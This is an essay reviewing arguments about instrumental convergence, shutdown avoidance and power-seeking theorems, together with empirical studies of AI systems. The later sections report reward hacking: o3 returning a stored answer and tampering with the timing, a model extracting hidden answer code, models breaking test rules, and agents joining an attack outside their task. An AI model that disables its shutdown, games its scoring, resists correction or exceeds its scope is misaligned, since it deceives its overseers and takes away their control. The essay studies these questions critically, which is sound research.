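It could disable the switch on the first day at a cost of 0.1. It would then be certain to finish, with a utility of 0.90. Three versions of this agent have the same task but make different choices:

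| Agent | Expects from leaving the switch | Expects from disabling it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not model shutdown | 1.0 | 0.9 | Leaves it |
| Understands shutdown | 0.60 | 0.90 | Disables it |
| Understands shutdown and loses 0.5 for interfering | 0.60 | 0.40 | Leaves it |

The first agent is just as likely to be shut down as the others, but it doesn't know that, so it sees disabling the switch as a waste of 0.1. If it learned how the switch worked, it would become the same as the second agent and disable the switch, with no change in its goal. The third agent knows everything the second one knows, but its goal also gives it a reason not to interfere. So disabling the switch requires both an understanding of shutdown and a goal that permits interference.

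Whether an agent disables the switch also depends on the length of the task. For a two-day task, the second agent would finish with probability 0.9025 if it left the switch alone, which is slightly better than disabling it. For tasks of three days or more, disabling it would be better. The third agent's penalty keeps it from interfering with the switch on tasks of up to 17 days. At 18 days, its chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone falls to just under 0.40, and disabling the switch becomes the better choice despite the penalty. A designer who tested this agent only on ten-day tasks might wrongly conclude that it would never interfere.

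More understanding can also remove the incentive. If the second agent learned that engineers always restart it the next morning, shutdown would only delay its task. If it learned that they would notice a disabled switch and replace the agent at once, disabling the switch would almost certainly lead to failure.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes instrumental goals using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, on which something is necessary *if* a certain end is to be achieved. People choose an AI's end, which then requires certain conditions, such as ten days of operation. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of advanced AI and not expect to eliminate them as faults. The third agent partly supports this view, because its designers removed the behavior for short tasks but would have to reconsider it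 for longer ones.

### An incentive is not a prediction

The second agent would disable its switch because it had only two options. Suppose it could also ask the engineers, without penalty, to let it finish, and that they would agree 95% of the time. If they refused, it would carry on with the usual risk of shutdown. Asking would give it an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.98, which is better than disabling the switch. Disabling the switch would still give it a better chance of finishing than doing nothing, so the incentive remains, but we would be wrong to predict that the agent will act on it.

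The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks Bostrom's thesis conflates an incentive with a prediction. The incentive is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals. The prediction is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

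*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals taken together. For example, disabling the switch helps the agent with the penalty finish the task but makes it worse off overall.

It is also unclear what it means for one thing to "help" with another. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. One account is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this doesn't specify what the act should be compared with. Disabling the switch makes finishing more likely than doing nothing does, but not more likely than asking permission and getting it.

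The usual argument that AI could be catastrophic depends on an even stronger prediction, that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most of us wouldn't want to rule the world, not only because we expect to fail. So an argument that AI agents would seek some power doesn't show that they would seek enough to disempower humanity.

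### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, final version 2021). They study an agent in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent receives a reward and chooses an action, and the action, sometimes together with chance, determines the next state. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward.

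Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, over many possible reward functions:

**power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]**

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can earn from state s onward, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average reward per step.

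For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down stays in one state, whose reward is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either will choose the one with the higher reward. The higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so this agent's power is 2/3.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves two main results. First, if one state's options include a copy of another state's options, with only the state names changed, then the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. Second, if two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the first action's region contains a copy of the second's, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions.

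"Most" here refers to the versions of a reward function produced by swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way. For any reward function, the theorems imply that at least as many of these versions favor the action with more options as favor the other. For example, an agent that cares only about where it ends up might be able to either shut down or go on to one of three other final states. If the four states have different rewards, those rewards can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so staying in operation is best in the other 18.

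Turner and colleagues had proved only that the share was at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that minimum to three quarters for one of their small example worlds. It adds that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make dying immediately the best choice in the video game Pac-Man.

These results don't depend on imagining that machines have human ambitions, which was one of the common objections to Omohundro and Bostrom. But they rely on several assumptions:

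- The agent follows an optimal policy, which few real AI systems do outside very simple tasks.
- Its goal takes the form of a reward for each state.
- It cares about the future. If γ is 0 and the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent cares only about its next state and is as likely to choose an action that leaves it few options as one that leaves it many.
- Counting the possible reward functions tells us something about the goal an agent will actually have.

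*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that later theorems extend the results to some non-optimal policies and to agents that learn their goals. Turner and colleagues don't say when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. According to Thorstad, they suggest that agents who care a lot about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but this is a conjecture, not one of their theorems.

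### Does counting reward functions predict behavior?

The first of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would matter if an AI were already trying to take over, because people could not easily turn it off. But the theorems don't show that an AI would try to take over.

In his second objection, the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

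In the example with four final states, replacing shutdown with nine sheep-counting states would give twelve states. Three quarters of the arrangements would now favor giving up control of the outside world, because their highest reward would be in Dreamland. If an actual agent would give up control for this reason, designers could deal with the danger by telling their AI about Dreamland. But if it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do.

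A defender could reply that most goals people give an AI concern the outside world, where one state can differ enormously from another. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would have no interest in sheep. That seems right, but it is an assumption about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorems were appealing largely because they seemed to need so few such assumptions. The Dreamland example shows that the theorems' predictions depend on how we divide the world into states, though it doesn't refute the theorems themselves.

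Thorstad's third objection is that counting the ways an agent's rewards could be swapped doesn't show which rewards it is likely to have. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values gives someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would produce many more swaps that favor crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of an AI's goals might favor avoiding shutdown, but its training may have made those goals unlikely.

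This is a good objection to treating the theorems as forecasts. But it only helps if training works well, and the theorems don't show whether it does. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would act like the superintelligence in Russell's story, which gives everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do if it had the means and a strong incentive.

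### Does keeping options open mean seeking power?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are selected at random and asks what decision theory leads us to expect of it. He finds that such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He doesn't find a similar tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and thinks the results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

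A tendency to keep options open can be very small. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to two final outcomes and the other to one. If the agent's values for the three outcomes are independent random numbers from the same range, it will choose the first door two-thirds of the time. If the first door leads to 100 outcomes and the second to 99, it will choose the first only 50.3% of the time.

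According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might not keep an agent's options open, because it would leave fewer agents to trade or otherwise interact with. But an agent that didn't want anything from people might not care about losing those options, and it might gain others by taking control of their factories and power stations. One could also object that Gallow's simplest model involves a single choice, so the agent can't put itself in a better position for later. Instrumental convergence is mainly about choices that improve an agent's later position, and these appear only in his models with more than one step.

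Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents will seek power by default. He also considers an agent with random goals, but measures its power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If an agent can do everything in position A that it could do in position B, and more, then some goals give it a reason to prefer A and none give it a reason to prefer B. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose A.

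Survival roughly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent's only option is inaction, and a surviving agent usually has that option too. Gallow had warned that such results can be uninteresting, because power is obviously useful if it means a cost-free ability to get what you want. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that an agent may accept a cost or a risk to gain power.

Most real choices are harder to rank because each one gives up something. Suppose a machine will pick one of four cities at random for an agent to live in. The agent can either remove one city, which gives each of the others a 1/3 chance, or raise one city's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. It isn't obvious which option gives the agent more power.

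| The agent's values | Strike one city | Favor one city |
|---|---|---|
| Three cities are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One city is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If an agent can either rule out a city or favor one, an agent that is happy almost anywhere will want to rule one out, while an agent that is hard to please will want to favor one. Tarsney uses choices like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will tend to choose unless we first know something about its goals.

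He thinks the argument is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would be easier to achieve with that power. An agent might still not seek it if it was already likely to get what it wanted, or if trying would mean giving up too much of what it wanted. The argument would be much less useful in a world with many powerful agents, where none could get close to absolute power.

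Power also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are all so easygoing that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Conflict begins when people want different toppings and won't give way.

Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He also leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when doing so requires sacrifices or is risky. But he points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

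### Would an agent keep its goal?

Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. If a program that makes paperclips has an exact copy elsewhere, losing one may hardly matter, because the other will go on making paperclips. But if someone changes the goals of both to making cakes, neither will make paperclips, even though both programs are still running.

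He allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had this goal, so that they would be more willing to deal with it. It might drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part took more resources than it was worth. It might also have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming more compassionate.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler also reject the general rule in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They distinguish between choosing suitable means to an end and choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis relies only on the first kind of rationality. They argue that an agent that drops its goal never fails to take the required means to a goal it has.

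In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, participants debated the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Turning it down fails her old goal, but she no longer has that goal. Southan stressed that he and his co-authors don't predict that AI systems will change their goals. They claim only that an AI that did so would not be instrumentally irrational.

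A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and must press the button to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In their view, rationality about means doesn't prohibit setting yourself up to fail at a goal you will no longer have when you fail.

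Much of the disagreement is about how an agent judges its future:

| How Marian judges the future | What she has reason to do |
|---|---|
| By the goal she has now | Press the button |
| By whatever goal she has at each later time | Switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve |
| By whether she fails at a goal while she still has it | Either press it or not |

The expected-utility formula usually describes the first kind of agent. Marian's present U assigns 1 to a blue wall and 0 to an unfinished wall, so pressing the button has the higher expected utility. For an agent like this, the critic is right. It is also hard to see how Marian wants a blue wall if she won't press a button to get one. But Southan and colleagues are right that treating her as this kind of agent is a further assumption, which merely having a goal may not justify.

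Another participant in the discussion thinks developers will probably build AI systems of the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it is an argument about what people are likely to build and not about rationality in general. (Tegmark's doubt about goal preservation is different again, since he expects an AI to reject its goal after learning where it came from.)

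Even an AI that judges the future by its present goal can't protect that goal from a change it doesn't expect. It gains a reason to stop its developers from retraining it only when it learns that they plan to. It might still let them go ahead if it also cared enough about their ability to correct it.

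## What AI agents have done with what they knew

The agents in the shutdown examples always chose the option with the highest expected utility. Real AI systems are less dependable, and some can state the right answer and then do something else. Suppose the delivery robot reports that the ice is too thin and drives onto it anyway. It may have calculated the expected utilities correctly but failed to choose the best option. It may know that its owner wants a dry crate but be pursuing something else, such as a bonus for short journeys, so its U isn't the owner's. Or it may have described its own U wrongly, telling its owner that it puts safety before speed when its routes show no such preference.

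Researchers have found all of these gaps in language models. Only the bonus-seeking robot clearly understands what its owner wants and chooses to do something else, so it matters which gap an experiment has found.

### Working out the best move and not making it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma2, a family of small and medium-sized language models from Google, on a simple game called a multi-armed bandit. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from a row of buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own average. The difficulty is dividing the presses between the best button so far and others that might be better.

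A standard method, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In a common version,

**score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)**

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. Suppose that after ten presses, the red button has averaged a reward of 0.5 over eight presses and the blue button 0.2 over two. Red scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and blue scores 0.2 + 1.52 = 1.72, so the player should press blue, because two presses are too few to rule it out. A button the player has never pressed counts as having an infinite score.

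Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma2 model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written reasoning, but even then it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (the paper's introduction gives 64%), it made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. The greedy button differs from the best one only when the best one is untried, so the model had usually worked out that it should try a new button before pressing one it had already tried.

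The models did the same when they played without these instructions. With ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only six or seven of them in 50 presses. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, it played almost as well as UCB, so it could use the information but hadn't gathered it on its own.

Schmied and colleagues improved the play of both smaller models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Each model trained on its own reasoning and the rewards that followed. Adding a bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons that the smallest model tried from 50% to 70%. Training also took that model from losing nearly every game of tic-tac-toe against a strong search program to drawing.

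Nothing in these results suggests that Gemma2 was pursuing anything except the reward. It behaved more like a beginner who can recite the rule but forgets it in play, and practice helped. Being greedy also wasn't always a bad strategy. With 20 buttons, trying each one uses up 20 of the 50 presses, and in such a short game the two larger models did better than UCB. Gemma2 also dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The researchers expected even larger models to show the same failures, but they didn't test any.

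### Knowing what the user wants and doing something else

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a gap that is harder to explain by inexperience. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one test, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already calculated the correct answer to check the result. o3's program found this stored answer and returned it, and also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

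METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. o3 behaved much like the genie that understands a wish perfectly and doesn't care about it. Earlier game-playing programs also exploited their scoring, but without any understanding of what their designers wanted. On some of METR's other tasks, o3 reliably replied that its hack *was* what the user intended, so it didn't always recognise when a hack went against the user's intention.

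Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. o3 still planned to hack in most runs when told to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It hacked in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR concedes that this story was contrived and that o3 could probably tell.

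The rate also depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on another set. In the second set, the models could see the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have given them the idea of doing so. Those tasks may also have been harder. People who took METR's tests were paid more for higher scores, which gave them a reason to cheat, but METR knows of only one person who did anything similar.

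An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 had the user's wishes in mind while it worked, but there is some evidence that it knew what it was doing. OpenAI ran a METR classifier over o3's private reasoning on 2,752 earlier requests. In the cases the classifier flagged, o3 had reasoned about the hack in much the same way as it openly described the hack.

More capable models have continued to cheat. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made its ability hard to measure. METR estimates how long a human would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR regards neither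 figure as robust.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has looked at the same problem in tests of computer hacking, where the rules limit what a model may attack. According to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked broke those limits at times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. An automated monitor counted these cases and may have missed some.

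AISI also asked the models about their conduct afterwards. They called their cheating wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, whereas o3 had answered "no" ten times. Some of the models may have misunderstood the rules, in which case they didn't knowingly go against what the testers wanted. The clearest cases are those in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating and then took it. AISI found some of these, although the models often cheated without any reasoning about it.

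A more serious case began during a test and spread beyond it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. They apparently did so to learn how they were scored.

### Professing a value and not acting on it

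A model's description of its values can also differ from its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares two rankings of the same values. For one, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values they favor in practice. For the other, they gave the models dilemmas and worked out which values the models' choices served. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first in their choices.

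The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. GPT-4o's correlation is so close to zero that its stated ranking was nearly useless for predicting its choices. Both models were also less consistent when describing their values than when choosing between actions, so the descriptions may partly reflect how the researchers worded each question. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, also found substantial mismatches between stated values and chosen actions, across 12 cultures and 11 social topics.

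People's choices, like those of AI models, only weakly match the values they report. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models and 55 people a standard questionnaire about values and a set of situations in which someone was asking for advice. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their decisions showed was about 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. Such a mismatch doesn't have to involve a hidden goal, since someone who sincerely values health may still skip the gym.

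In all three studies, the "actions" were answers to written questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. The researchers first asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's answers. The rankings were coherent enough to predict about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

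Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Under the instructions, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won a competition. One version named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two texts without knowing which was which. If the preferences had worked as incentives, the judges should usually have picked the text written for the high-ranked outcome. They picked it 51.2% of the time, close to chance.

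The researchers also checked that other changes to the instructions could affect quality:

| Change to the instructions | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added plea for a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better than they did by default, and the judges could tell. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent set of stated preferences isn't evidence that those preferences motivate a model in other settings. Harmful outcomes did make the writing worse, which suggests that consequences can affect essay quality when training has taught a model to avoid them. Essay quality may therefore be a reasonable place to look for motives, even though a good essayist would write well whether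 or not a charity they liked stood to gain.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conduct by making 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that models would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one at the study's reference level. A model that professes honesty may avoid the questions that are hardest to answer honestly without ever lying. However, users rarely offer a model a choice of questions, so this preference may have little effect in ordinary use.

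### Do values change as models become more capable?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models develop more definite values as they grow. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They compared the answers with each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

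One sign of coherent preferences is that they don't go round in circles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no ranking of the three. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form a circle, because two of the eight possible sets of answers do. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. These models also came closer than smaller ones to valuing gambles as the expected-utility formula requires. When they answered open-ended questions, they named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

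More capable models also had more similar values. They were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also more opposed to having their values changed later, as the theory of goal preservation predicts. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

The values that the researchers inferred included some that few people would call true. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The growing agreement between models might encourage a moral realist who expects better reasoners to find the same moral truths, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because their developers trained them on much the same text. If the researchers are right, the agreement is evidence about current training, not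 about intelligence in general.

Critics have questioned whether these rankings are value systems. Zhou and Ackerman reproduced the coherent rankings but found in their competition that the rankings didn't motivate better work. Mazeika and colleagues assume that a model has a single ranking and that its inconsistent answers are random noise around it, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that the inconsistencies follow patterns that such noise can't produce.

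Suppose, for example, that a model ranks three outcomes in the order A, B, C on 40% of occasions, B, C, A on 30%, and C, A, B on 30%. It then prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. If it had a single ranking with random noise, it would also prefer A to C at least 70% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. Each of the three rankings is coherent, but it would be a mistake to average them and call the result the model's values.

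The broader claim that preferences become more coherent has held up better. Wang and colleagues also found fewer circular preferences and stronger preferences in more capable models, using tasks that the models had to perform. The models shared many preferences about types of question but agreed less about which occupations' work they would rather do. Some preferences were hard to trace to anything developers reward. For instance, more capable models were generally more inclined to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, although training often rewards that kind of work.

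An AI with coherent preferences can still behave badly, and coherence would make a saboteur better at sabotage. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. So there is reasonable evidence that more capable models have had more coherent preferences, but much less evidence that they have had better ones.

### Lack of skill, trained motives or role-play

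Lack of skill explains Gemma2's mistakes well but o3's conduct poorly, because o3 needed considerable skill to find and return the stored answer. Difficulty may still have contributed, since a model that can't solve a task has more to gain by cheating. The most persistent cheating AISI found was on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. But a student who can't answer an exam question cheats only if she wants the marks. Similarly, difficulty explains why a model would need to cheat, but not why it cares about the score.

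Training could supply that motive. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a high score, including tricks the developers didn't notice. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in the tests, so it had probably learned to cheat in training and carried the behavior over. This would explain why the hacking was so common when o3 could see how the scoring worked, and why asking it not to cheat had so little effect.

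The models in AISI's tests often tried several different ways to cheat, sometimes within one run, which suggests a goal rather than a habit. A habit usually consists of particular movements, such as reaching for a light switch even during a power cut, while we would expect an agent with a goal to try different ways of reaching it. The goal is harder to identify. It could be a high score, a completed task or the approval of whoever checks the work, and all of these would lead to much the same behavior in a test.

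Role-play is the third possibility. Language models learn from text by many kinds of writers, so a model might answer a question about cheating as an honest assistant would and approach a programming contest as a ruthless competitor would. METR suggests that models may treat its tests as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. This is especially plausible in hacking exercises, where the assignment is to break into things. The three-ranking example also fits if each ranking belongs to a different character.

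This explanation is most convincing for professed values, because a questionnaire and a dilemma call for different kinds of writing. It is less convincing for o3, which kept cheating even when METR told it a story in which cheating would have serious consequences, though the story was contrived and so is weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues also found that models did up to 6.6% worse when told to hold a value than when asked to pick the option that matched it. Models may be better at recognising what a certain kind of person would do than at acting as that person.

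Role-play and trained motives can also produce the same behavior. If training leads a model to play a ruthless competitor whenever it detects a scoring program, a user will get the same stolen answer as from a model with a trained motive to score highly. The difference matters more to developers, who might be able to change a role by describing the situation differently but would have to change the training to remove a motive.

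### Evidence about far more capable systems

Gemma2's trouble with buttons is poor evidence about a superintelligence, since more skill and practice would probably remove it. The reward hacking is more relevant because more capable models still do it, but METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign and easy to spot. These cases don't establish that a much more capable system would cheat on a larger scale, since developers have commercial reasons to prevent cheating and may succeed.

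If developers seem to have stopped a model from cheating, it will be hard to tell whether the model has stopped or has become better at hiding its cheating. A developer can use a monitor to catch cheating and penalize the model for it, but this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR would prefer developers to fix each flaw in the scoring when they find it. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR treats the model's fairly open misconduct as a somewhat reassuring sign that OpenAI could detect worse behavior. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

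No current system understands everything, so the cases also can't refute the view that complete understanding would bring good motives, but they do make it harder to defend. When o3 returned the stored answer, it could already say that the user didn't want this, and it is difficult to name a further fact that would have stopped it. A defender would have to say that o3 lacked a deeper grasp of why the user's wishes mattered. That may be so, but learning a law of nature wouldn't provide that, and none of these experiments tested whether models that know more physics behave differently.
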